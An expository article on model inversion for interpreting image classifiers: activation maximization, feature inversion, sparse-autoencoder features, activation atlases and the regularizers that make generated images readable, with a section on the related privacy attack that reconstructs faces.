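# Model inversion as explanation: generating the inputs a trained model responds to

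## What it means to invert a model, and what it is meant to explain

Model inversion is the search for an input that makes a trained model give a chosen output, or makes a chosen part of it respond strongly, without changing the model. An image classifier normally takes a photograph and returns a label. Inversion starts from a label, such as "banana", and uses a computer to search for an image to which the classifier gives a very high banana score. People do this for several reasons, including spying on the individuals whose photographs were in the training data. The main reason here is explanation, since a person can look at the resulting image as an example of what the model has learned.

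### From an input to a score

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if the image is in colour). The list passes through a series of layers, each made up of units. A typical unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the same unit repeats at every position across the image, and the full set of copies is called a channel.

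The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class. The activations there are called logits: raw scores, which can take any value. A function named softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities p that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights. Training and inversion both depend on gradients, which are lists of slopes. The gradient of the banana logit with respect to the image lists, for each pixel, how much the logit would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Changing all the pixels in proportion to their slopes raises the logit more than any other small change of the same size. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes all these slopes in a single backward pass through the network, and it can compute the slopes with respect to the weights just as easily.

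Training uses the slopes for the weights. It keeps each image and its correct label fixed and repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, across a large collection of examples. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and shifts the pixels instead. The two procedures are almost the same, which is why inversion appeared almost as soon as backpropagation did.

### The search, written down

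The basic problem fits on one line:

x* = argmax a(x)

In words: x* is the input x for which the activation a is highest. The target a can be a logit, a single unit, a channel, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. Some directions come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into parts that each tend to stand for one concept; such a part is an SAE feature. Whatever the target, the usual method is gradient ascent. It begins with some input, often random noise, and repeats the step

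x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t

where ε is a small step size and ∂a/∂x_t is the gradient at the current input.

If a unit computes a(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the image of a fixed overall length ρ that activates it most can be calculated without a search. That image is x* = ρw/‖w‖, a picture of the unit's own weights. For example, a unit with positive weights along a diagonal line and negative ones beside it yields an image of a diagonal edge. The length must be fixed because making any image with w·x > 0 more intense raises the activation without limit. Deeper in the network, the activation depends on the pixels in a much more complicated way and there is no such formula, so gradient ascent finds a nearby peak that may not be the highest.

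The cap on length is the simplest example of a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that steers the search. Searches need more than this cap, because plain ascent tends to produce inputs that score very well but look something like television static. A regularizer usually expresses a prior, an assumption about what realistic inputs look like, which the researcher either writes by hand or has another model learn from data.

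Activation maximization searches for an input that activates a chosen target in the model as strongly as possible. Feature inversion instead takes the whole pattern of activations that a network produced for a real image and searches for an input that reproduces it, which helps show how much information about the image the activations retain. Both methods generate their examples, whereas a dataset example is a real input, found by running a collection through the model and keeping whatever activated the target most.

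### From spelling to dumbbells

Alexander Linden, one of the method's pioneers, wrote up its history in a newsgroup post, *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992). The earliest work he could find was by Ronald Williams. *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) describes propagating the error back to the input units and changing their activations instead of the weights. Williams tested the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that turned written words into speech sounds. He ran it backward to try to spell words from their pronunciation.

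Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the method independently and gave it a general form, which they set out more fully in a 1990 journal article, "Inversion of Neural Networks by Gradient Descent". They already saw it as a tool for examining networks. They also recognized a difficulty that remains today, which is that many inputs can produce the same output, and the one the search finds depends on where it starts. Linden mentions experiments on handwritten digits and a way to use inversion to improve a classifier. Inversion could generate counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes, a person could label them correctly, and retraining on them would move the boundary.

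In those years, an explanation was often a rule. *Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2006) presents HYPINV, an algorithm that uses the inputs found by inversion to extract rules from a network. The rules take the form of hyperplanes, flat boundaries that amount to statements such as "if this weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, the answer is A". Users can have the rules match the network as closely as they want, but a closer match requires more complicated rules. This approach makes sense when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities, but when they are thousands of pixels, a rule about brightness values is about as hard to read as the network itself, and a picture is a more natural output.

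Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) coined the term "activation maximization" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They had trained networks on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, and wanted to see what units in the second and third layers computed. They found it unsatisfactory to look up the dataset examples that activated a unit, because it was unclear how many to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image was responsible for the activation. Instead, they started from random pixels and searched among images of a fixed norm for one that activated the unit as strongly as possible. They ran the search from nine random starts, and most searches for a given unit arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because it isn't mathematically guaranteed. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that the patterns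 were mostly specific to the unit they came from.

These were small networks and small images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximized

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I, and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. The search began from a blank image. The results show class-specific shapes, often several times over in one frame, with different aspects of the class's appearance mixed together.

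Two years later, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post, brought the technique to a much wider public. It is best remembered for hallucinatory pictures made by amplifying whatever a network detected in an existing photograph, so that clouds, for example, turned into animals. It also contains the example that people still cite for inversion as explanation.

People train a classifier to recognise forks by showing it many examples, hoping that it learns what matters (a handle and two to four tines) and ignores what doesn't, such as colour and orientation. A correct label on a test photograph is weak evidence that this happened. To check what a network had learned, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for a class. The images for the dumbbell class contained dumbbells, but each had a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. They concluded that the network had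 "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and guessed that this might be because its training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

This explanation is a guess, and the post gives no count of training photographs with and without arms. It also doesn't report the obvious follow-up tests of whether a dumbbell alone on a floor gets a lower score and whether a bare flexed arm gets a high one. But the generated images suggest both predictions, which someone who had seen only the classifier's accuracy would have had no reason to consider.

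### Causes and correlates

Generating an input from noise can reveal differences between classifiers that their top-scoring photographs don't show. For example, one dumbbell classifier might respond only to the metal weights, while another responds to the weights and to arms. If most dumbbell photographs in a large collection include somebody lifting them, the top-scoring photographs will show arms for both classifiers, and nobody could tell the two apart by looking. When the search starts from noise, an arm forms only for the second classifier. Making pixels look more like an arm doesn't change the first classifier's score, so the gradient never pushes the image that way.

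The central claim for using inversion as explanation is that it can separate what causes a model's behaviour from what "merely correlate[s] with the causes". *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill that became the standard introduction to the subject, describes it in these terms. A "cause" here is whatever raises the number inside the model. In the world, an arm merely accompanies a dumbbell, but in the Google network it was apparently one of the causes of the dumbbell score. This is the kind of mismatch one would like inversion to find.

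Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, make the same argument about individual units. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. They add that the most revealing image for a unit may not exist in any collection, and that the nine top-activating photographs usually shown may capture only one of several things that activate it. Dataset examples also have strengths. They are real and varied, and they can show what activates a unit weakly as well as what activates it most.

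The argument has gaps. Plain gradient ascent finds causes that no photograph contains. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) produced random-looking images that digit classifiers assigned to a chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9. Such an image does cause the response, but it may have little to do with how the model handles actual digits. This is a problem of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what a model does on real inputs. A strong prior makes the images more realistic but can also bring back the correlates. A generator trained mostly on images of dumbbells in people's hands, for example, may draw the hand whether or not the classifier responds to it. The prior in the Google post was mild (neighbouring pixels should resemble each other, as they do in natural images) and did not favour arms, which makes the dumbbell case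 more convincing than a more realistic picture would have been. The argument also leaves open whether people can read causes off generated images better than off photographs, which later experiments tested.

Inversion is also easy to confuse with attribution, the other large family of methods for explaining image models. Attribution methods estimate which parts of a particular input were responsible for a particular decision. Simonyan and colleagues introduced one in the same paper as their class images. They computed the gradient of the class logit once, at a particular photograph, and displayed its magnitude at each pixel as a map. Bright areas mark pixels where a small change would affect the logit most. Inversion uses the same kind of gradient to change the input step by step, but this method leaves the photograph unchanged, and the map applies only to that photograph.

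The two methods can expose the same type of fault, one by examining a single decision and the other by examining a class in general. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) draw much the same distinction in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*. They trained a small network to find the fewest pixels of a photograph that preserve a classifier's decision. For one photograph of a dog, those pixels included the leash. This reveals a good deal about that decision, but not whether leashes matter to the class in general. Because the dumbbell images concern the whole class, they don't show whether an arm was decisive in any given photograph.

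### The privacy attack of the same name

In computer security, "model inversion" usually means an attack that uses a model to recover private information. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, asked whether somebody with access to a face-recognition model and a person's name could recover that person's face. They trained three kinds of network on seven photographs of each of 40 people, then searched for the image that received the highest probability for a given name. This is essentially the procedure for making a class image.

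They tested the results on crowd workers, who saw a reconstructed face and either picked the same person out of five photographs or answered that the person was absent. For softmax regression, the simplest of the three models, the workers were right 75% of the time, and when the person was present they picked the correct photograph up to 87% of the time. The two deeper networks classified faces more accurately but gave blurrier reconstructions. The linear case above suggests why softmax regression gave sharper ones. It has no hidden layers, so its logits are weighted sums of the pixels, and the search returns something close to a template of the weights.

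An attacker who inverts a model succeeds when the resulting image resembles a person in the training data. Someone who inverts it to explain it wants to know what the model responds to, and may learn the most from an image that resembles nothing in the data.

Class images mostly don't reveal training photographs. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) argues that inversion yields an average of the features that characterize a class, and that in face recognition this average looks like somebody only because each class is one person. To check this, the paper inverts a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in which a class might contain all sorts of airplanes, and the resulting images show no recognizable object. "Average" is a little loose, since the search maximizes a score and never averages any photographs. *Reconstructing Training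 Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) says more carefully that the image contains features the classifier identifies with the class, so it may resemble any picture of the person, whether or not that picture was in the training set. The 2015 experiment fits this reading, because the photographs of the target that Fredrikson and colleagues showed to the workers came from outside the training set, so the workers were recognizing the person rather than a training photograph.

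Attacks have become much better since. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), current attacks search among the outputs of an image generator trained on public data, because maximizing the probability directly gives unrealistic images. The faces now look like photographs, but they aren't necessarily copies of training photographs, and the usual score can't show whether they are. According to *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), almost all studies count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private data, assigns the image to the right person. In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how closely reconstructions matched each individual training image. They found that many images resist even the most advanced attack, although attacks do recover a person's general appearance.

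A generated class image closely resembles a particular record when the members of the class are nearly alike, or when the model has memorized its data. Memorization is more likely in an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that it can also happen early in training, for example when a very large model learns from a small dataset. A recognizable face does not prove memorization, however. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) ran the 2015 attack on a face model at successive stages of training, and the attack worked as soon as the model generalized well enough.

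Recovering actual records requires a different calculation, which in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* starts from the weights. Under certain conditions, training moves a network toward a state in which its weights satisfy equations involving the training examples nearest the boundary between classes. The method searches for examples that satisfy those equations. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) proves that these training examples can be recovered exactly for one narrow type of two-layer network. The prospects for recovery look poorer in general. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that without prior knowledge of the data, the equations have infinitely many other solutions, some of them arbitrarily far from the real training set. In its experiments, exact copies of training examples appeared only by chance.

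## Choosing which part of the model to invert

The dumbbell images came from raising a class score, so they showed what the Google network as a whole counted as a dumbbell. They couldn't show which part of the network responded to the arm, or whether that part also served other classes. Answering those questions takes a different target, and these are the usual choices:

| Target | What the search does | What the result can show |
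|---|---|---|
| Class logit | Raises the raw score of one class | What counts as evidence for the class |
| Class probability | Raises one class's score relative to all the others | What separates the class from its rivals |
| Neuron | Raises one unit at one position in the image | What the unit responds to at that spot |
| Channel | Raises the same unit at every position | The unit's preferred pattern, often repeated across the image |
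| Whole layer | Raises the sum of the squared activations in a layer | Whatever the layer already responds to in a starting image |
| Direction | Raises a weighted combination of units | What the combination stands for |
| SAE feature | Raises one output of a sparse autoencoder | A single concept, if the autoencoder has isolated one |
| Full activation pattern | Matches all the activations recorded for a real image | What the layer retains about that image |

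### Logits, probabilities and layers

A logit and a probability may look interchangeable, but they can lead to different images. The softmax formula gives the logarithm of a class's probability as

log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

so a search can raise p_k either by raising the class's own logit or by lowering those of its rivals. Suppose the banana and lemon logits are both 5 and all the others are negligible. The banana probability is then 50%. Lowering the lemon logit to 0 lifts it above 99%, although the image looks no more like a banana than before. According to *Feature Visualization*, suppressing the alternatives is often the easiest route, and logits gave better images in practice.

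The article also considers another explanation, that softmax simply makes the search harder. This has some merit, since the slope of p_k is proportional to p_k and is tiny when a search begins with a probability of one in a thousand. Working with the logarithm removes that problem. But the article reports that the images seemed no better with a version of this remedy, which counts against the second explanation.

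Inside the network, the usual target is a channel, and most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximize one. Targeting a whole layer mostly amplifies existing responses. The slope of a squared activation a² is 2a, so the units that already respond most strongly get the largest push. The 2015 Google pictures turned clouds into animals this way. Such images show what a layer picks up in a particular picture but little about any one part of the layer.

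### Neurons with several meanings

A single neuron is sometimes a good choice, but some neurons respond to unrelated things. In GoogLeNet, the classifier that *Feature Visualization* examines, one neuron responds to many kinds of ball, while another responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Feature Visualization* found this by generating several images at once and rewarding them for differing from one another. An ordinary search returns one image, which might show only a cat's face and lead someone to label the neuron "cat" without learning that it also responds to cars.

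Neurons like this are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. A layer of four neurons, for example, could represent six concepts by assigning each one a different pair. Every neuron would then respond to three concepts, but each pair would still identify just one. The scheme fails when many concepts appear at once, because all four neurons are then active and it is impossible to tell which pairs activated them. Larger layers have room for far more concepts. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains that a space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles.

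Some neurons respond to a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes layers that contain both these and mixed neurons, and suggests that whole neurons may be reserved for the network's most important or frequent concepts. This fits an older finding in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often produce interpretable images, but less often than single neurons do.

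If concepts correspond to directions, the difficulty is finding the right ones. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that separates the network's activations on images containing a concept, such as a car, from its activations on other images. The probe's weights define a "car" direction, and a search can then look for inputs that maximize activation along it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 concepts in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The probes were right 81% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a second set of probes without any pictures of the concept, using images that the first probes had wrongly accepted as positive examples, and these probes reached 74%.

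A probe can do well by detecting a concept's usual surroundings. For example, the image that activation maximization produced for the "car" direction appeared to include road and vegetation. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that it shared with the second probe, the road and vegetation became much less prominent. They also point out that people rarely question a direction found with a probe, because it already has a name.

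### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming concepts in advance. It consists of an encoder E, which turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of numbers, and a decoder D, which turns the list back into activations. The standard training objective, as given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is to minimize the average of

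‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ‖E(h)‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total size of the numbers in the list, which pushes most of them to zero, so a few features must account for each input. In the four-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would have six outputs, one for each pair.

Researchers developed the method largely on language models, but it also works on image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied it to the early layers of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), where earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that detect curves at various orientations. The autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps in this family and that nobody could have found by examining neurons one at a time.

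Inverting an SAE feature takes only one extra step. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) passed an image through a ResNet-18 classifier and the resulting activations through the SAE's encoder, then followed the gradient of one feature back through both networks to the pixels. Starting from noise, the search produced circular shapes and then an object with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This was a fairly easy case because the classifier had only ten classes, including golf balls, and the SAE took its input from just before the final layer, so the feature was close to the class itself.

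An SAE feature is also less fixed than a neuron because it depends on a second network, the autoencoder. Flovik notes that retraining the autoencoder can produce a different set of features.

### Raw channels and SAE features in Stable Diffusion

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of target comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it over a series of time-steps. It works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on subjects drawn in many artistic styles. They inverted individual channels of the layer, and then features from an SAE that other researchers had trained on that layer.

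A target can play different roles early and late in the process, and there are 1,000 time-steps, so inverting it at every one would be impractical. The method has four steps:

1. Find out when the target is active. The researchers ran the model on its training set, recorded the 20 strongest features at each time-step, and chose up to three time-steps at which the target appeared in this list most often.
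2. Make a starting image by steering, which means adding the target's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates a picture.
3. Run 100 steps of gradient ascent on the latent, with regularizers to suppress artifacts. The U-Net, the part of the model that removes noise, expects a certain amount of it at each time-step, so the researchers ran the search both with and without adding that amount and kept the better result.
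4. Decode the latent into an image, and compare it with dataset examples and with steered images.

Searching over latents was about ten times faster than searching over pixels, because the gradient didn't have to pass through the decoder. Without the starting image, every test search for either kind of target degenerated into noise.

Raw channel 25 produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Its dataset examples were all animals, including dogs, cats and bears. Its activation reached 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. Channel 1214 reached 11.7, compared with a normal 2.5 to 3.5, and produced butterfly shapes at one time-step and noise at the other two. The searches had clearly raised the activations, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski concluded that the results were "adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions", inputs that produce very high activations but show nothing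 coherent.

SAE features gave much clearer images. Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three time-steps, and others produced roses, cables and waterfall foam. The most interesting was feature 9984, which produced delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every time-step and from every random start. The dataset examples had no object or texture in common, and someone shown only those would probably have looked for a shared subject. Once the generated images had suggested what to look for, it was easy to see that the examples were all composed along the same diagonal.

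The diagonals can't have come from the starting images, since steering with feature 9984 gave greyish pictures without consistent diagonal structure. Steering shows what a feature does to the output, whereas inversion shows what activates it. Steering can be informative in other settings. For example, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) adds a feature to an image encoder as it processes a blank white picture, and has an attached language model describe the result.

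Activation levels don't explain why the SAE images were clearer. Feature 9984 peaked at 10.6, roughly three times its highest observed value in normal operation (3 to 4), and channel 25 reached a similar multiple of its own normal level. Channel 25 is only a mild example of a mixed unit, since "parts of animals" is a broad category but a much more coherent one than cats and cars. The researchers also tuned the regularizers and steering strength by eye, separately for each variant, so the target wasn't the only thing that changed.

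Szokalski and Modrzejewski evaluated the images qualitatively, using only their own judgment, because they say the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. They say the study covers the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features, which they used for tuning, but features 9984 and 10331 come from much further down the list. The study makes a good case that inversion can reveal something that dataset examples obscure, but it can't show how often this happens because it presents selected successes. If the diagonal reading is right, mirroring the dataset examples from left to right should weaken the feature's response, which would be easy to test.

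### Reconstructing an image from its activations

Each search above raises a single number, whereas feature inversion matches thousands at once. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used feature inversion to study deep image classifiers.

The procedure starts by running a photograph x₀ through the network and recording the activations h₀ = f(x₀) at the chosen layer. The search then begins from random pixels x, measures the mismatch L = ‖f(x) − h₀‖², and repeats the step

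x ← x − η ∇_x L

where η is the step size. *Readout Representation* (2025) uses the same rule in its simplest version. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, to keep noise out.

The reconstruction is rarely identical to the photograph, and the differences help show which information the layer discards. Suppose a layer records only the average of two pixels. Brightness values of 5 and 5 give the same activation as 2 and 8, so repeated inversions would produce the same average but different individual values. Inverting a real layer many times likewise shows which information it keeps, because that information stays constant across the reconstructions while the information it discards varies freely.

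A faster approach is to train a second network to turn activations into images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did this and found that they could recover colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. But a network trained to minimize pixel errors returns roughly the average of all the images that fit the activations. The result is blurry wherever those images differ, and it doesn't show how they differ.

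Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs*, dealt with this by generating many images for the same activations. For FaceNet, a face-recognition network, they generated 250 images for each of 100 photographs. The variation among the images grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the deeper layers the pose of the head changed freely, as it should, since a person's identity doesn't depend on it. Glasses, however, remained visible in every layer. A generator could cause this by itself, for instance if its training data lacked variety, but a separate test supported the finding. Changing the glasses in a photograph moved FaceNet's output further than changing the hair colour, beard, age or smile did. A person who puts on glasses may therefore become harder for FaceNet to recognize.

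Current methods use diffusion models to fill in the missing detail. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained one to generate images from the activations of a classifier's last spatial layer, which in ResNet50 is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. They reconstructed 10,000 photographs for each of three classifiers and ran each classifier on its reconstructions. The classifier's top prediction was the same for the reconstruction as for the original photograph 63% of the time for ResNet50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2. Reconstructions from the two newer networks also matched the original colours and fine detail more closely, which suggests that their last spatial layers keep more of the image.

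However, agreement on the class is weak evidence that an inversion worked. Given only the name of a class, the same diffusion model produced images that ResNet50 put in that class 68% of the time. Better evidence is that the reconstructions reproduced each photograph's layout and, to a fair degree, its activations.

Neukirch and colleagues also tried averaging the activations over all positions before inverting them, and agreement on the top prediction fell to between 18% and 23%. These low figures reflect a failure of the image generator. The classifiers make their own predictions from this average, so it retains the information needed to recognize the object, and an exact inversion would reproduce the prediction every time.

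The same problem affects feature inversion in general, because a poor reconstruction can mean either that the layer discarded something or that the inversion method missed it. Better methods make the second explanation less likely. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) first predicts the average image that fits the activations and how the fitting images vary around it, then uses the activations again to guide the generation. On all five networks tested, the results reproduced the activations more closely than the paper's reimplementation of FeatInv did. The method aims to recover usable pictures, though, and the generator still fills in any detail that the activations don't determine, so a sharp whisker in the reconstruction doesn't prove that the layer recorded one.

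Feature inversion can also target selected channels and positions instead of a whole layer. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) argues that matching the selected activations is not enough, because a feature doesn't exist apart from the computation that produced it. The search may find an input that produces the same values through a different computation. The paper proposes tracing the selected activations back through the network as it operated on the original image, which answers the narrower question of what the feature extracted from that image.

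### Assembling an activation atlas

Each inversion covers only one image, and nobody can look through a million of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) combines inversion with a map. It ran a million random training photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each, as a list of perhaps 512 numbers. It then used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges such lists on a flat surface so that similar ones tend to lie close together, and drew a grid over the result. For each cell, it averaged the activations and generated an image for the average.

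The search doesn't match the average v exactly. It maximizes

(h·v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

where h is the list of activations that the generated image produces at a position. This is the ordinary score for a direction, h·v, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between h and v raised to the power n. The plain score can rise simply because h gets longer, even if it points somewhat the wrong way. The extra factor rewards getting the mixture of units right. Each cell also has a label, for the class whose logit its average activation most supports.

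In a middle layer, the atlas shows animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs and feet below them, followed by bare ground that gradually changes to beaches and then open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Comparing layers shows how the network combines concepts. Sand and water, which both support the class "sandbar", are separate in the middle layer but appear together in a single cell in the last layer.

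The average of several activation patterns may not be a pattern that any image produces. When Neukirch and colleagues blended the activations of two photographs, the reconstruction typically matched the blend worst when the two were weighted equally. This should be less of a problem for the cells of an atlas, since UMAP tends to put similar activations together. But a path that is smooth on the flat map, such as the one from a single fruit to a pile of them, may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions. An atlas also contains only the activations that its photographs produced, so one built from everyday photographs can't show how the network would respond to an X-ray.

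## Generating an image by gradient ascent

Once a researcher has chosen a target, such as the banana logit or a single channel, generating an image for it takes a short loop:

1. Start from an image of faint random noise. For a classifier that takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, this is a list of 150,528 numbers.
2. Run the image through the network and record the target's activation, a(x).
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient ∂a/∂x.
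4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when the activation reaches a chosen threshold, or after a fixed number of steps.

The loop needs only a few lines of code, but on its own it almost never produces a usable picture. According to *Feature Visualization*, the result is noise even with a carefully tuned step size. A long enough run brings out some of what the unit detects, but high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes every pixel or two, dominate the image.

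The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The regularizer R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much it counts. Each step then follows both gradients:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε (∂a/∂x_t − λ ∂R/∂x_t)

Some priors are easier to apply as an operation than to write as a penalty. For example, the program can blur the image slightly before adding the gradient:

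x_(t+1) = r(x_t) + ε ∂a/∂x_t

Here r is the blur. Nguyen and colleagues point out that r can be any operation, including one that has no gradient.

### How weak pixels add up

A made-up linear unit shows where the noise comes from. It has 1,002 inputs and computes the score w·x. Two of the inputs mean something to a person, and have weights of 2 and 1. The other 1,000 are noise pixels with a weight of 0.1 each. Suppose the penalty is 0.5x² on every input. An input with weight w then adds wx − 0.5x² to the objective, which is highest when x = w. So the best image is a copy of the weights, and its score is

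2² + 1² + 1,000 × 0.1² = 4 + 1 + 10 = 15

Two thirds of the score comes from noise, although each noise pixel has a value of only 0.1, a twentieth of the strongest input. If we raise the penalty on the noise pixels to 5x², the expression 0.1x − 5x² peaks at x = 0.01. Each noise pixel then contributes 0.001 to the score, and all of them together contribute 1. The score falls to 6, of which 5 comes from the meaningful inputs. The image with the lower score is a much better explanation, so a very high activation does not prove that a search went well.

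The arithmetic also explains why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs, often photographs with changes too small to notice, that a classifier gets badly wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes such errors to many tiny changes that add up. If every pixel may change by a fixed small amount, the largest possible change in a linear score grows with the number of pixels. In the example, raising each noise pixel by 0.05 adds 5 points, as much as the two meaningful inputs contribute together. The method for finding an adversarial example is much the same as for generating an explanatory image, except that the search usually starts from a photograph instead of noise.

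Real networks are not linear, and the linear account of adversarial examples is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that account and found significant non-linear behaviour even very close to an image, more of it in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear example shows how weak pixels can outweigh a recognizable shape, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks respond to the patterns they do.

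Part of the reason is the design of convolutional networks. Many of their layers skip positions to save computation. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its neighbouring placements overlap on every second pixel, so the gradient is stronger there. *Feature Visualization* shows that each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the search adds that pattern to the image at every step.

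### Smoothing and random shifts

No real image comes with its noise pixels labelled, so researchers use high frequency as a stand-in for noise. Total variation, the most common penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ (x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j))² + (x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j))²

The penalty on squared differences between neighbouring pixels is high for a checkerboard and low for a smooth patch of sky, but it is also lower for a blurred edge than for a sharp one. A jump in brightness from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise spread over ten equal steps adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Blurring the image at each step of gradient ascent also suppresses sharp edges. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges better, though *Feature Visualization* describes this as only a slight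 improvement.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that activate the target across many slightly different versions build up. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so one step tends to undo what another added, whereas an eye is barely changed by the same shift. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, also change the colours at random, add noise that fades to nothing by the end of the run, and average each step over eight altered copies of the image.

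Applying random transformations during the search makes the final activation much lower. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect for FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it). A standard search raised class logits to 3.2 on average with the transformations and 12.4 without them, but the images made without them were further from real photographs. Most of the extra activation presumably came from patterns that lose their effect when the image shifts slightly. The model does respond to those patterns, so a search that excludes them gives a cleaner but less complete account of what the model responds to.

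### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, some long and some only a couple of pixels across. The Fourier transform converts pixels into a list of coefficients, which record the strength and position of each wave, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts them back. Instead of changing pixels, a search can change a set of coefficients z and compute the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z)

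The scaling factors s shrink the short waves (⊙ means that each coefficient is multiplied by its own factor). The factors are usually proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency, because the strength of the waves in photographs falls off at about that rate.

To see what the scaling does in the linear example, we can return to the original penalty of 0.5x² on every input, but write each noise pixel as x = 0.1u and let the search change u. The noise pixels now move 100 times more slowly, because the factor of 0.1 applies both in the gradient and in converting u back into x. With a step size of 0.1, the meaningful inputs contribute almost their full 5 points after 50 steps, while the noise contributes only 0.5. After 5,000 steps, the noise contributes 9.9. The scaling doesn't change the best image, but stopping the search early gives a much cleaner one.

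Optimization researchers call this kind of rescaling preconditioning. Unlike blurring, it still lets a sharp edge form if the gradient keeps pointing toward one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The search was still improving after very many steps, which suggests that it was merely slow, but preconditioning reduced the noise even with every other regularizer switched off. In the linear example, both explanations hold, because slowing the noise down acts as a regularizer as long as the run is short. With a deep network, the objective has many peaks, so preconditioning can also change which peak the search reaches.

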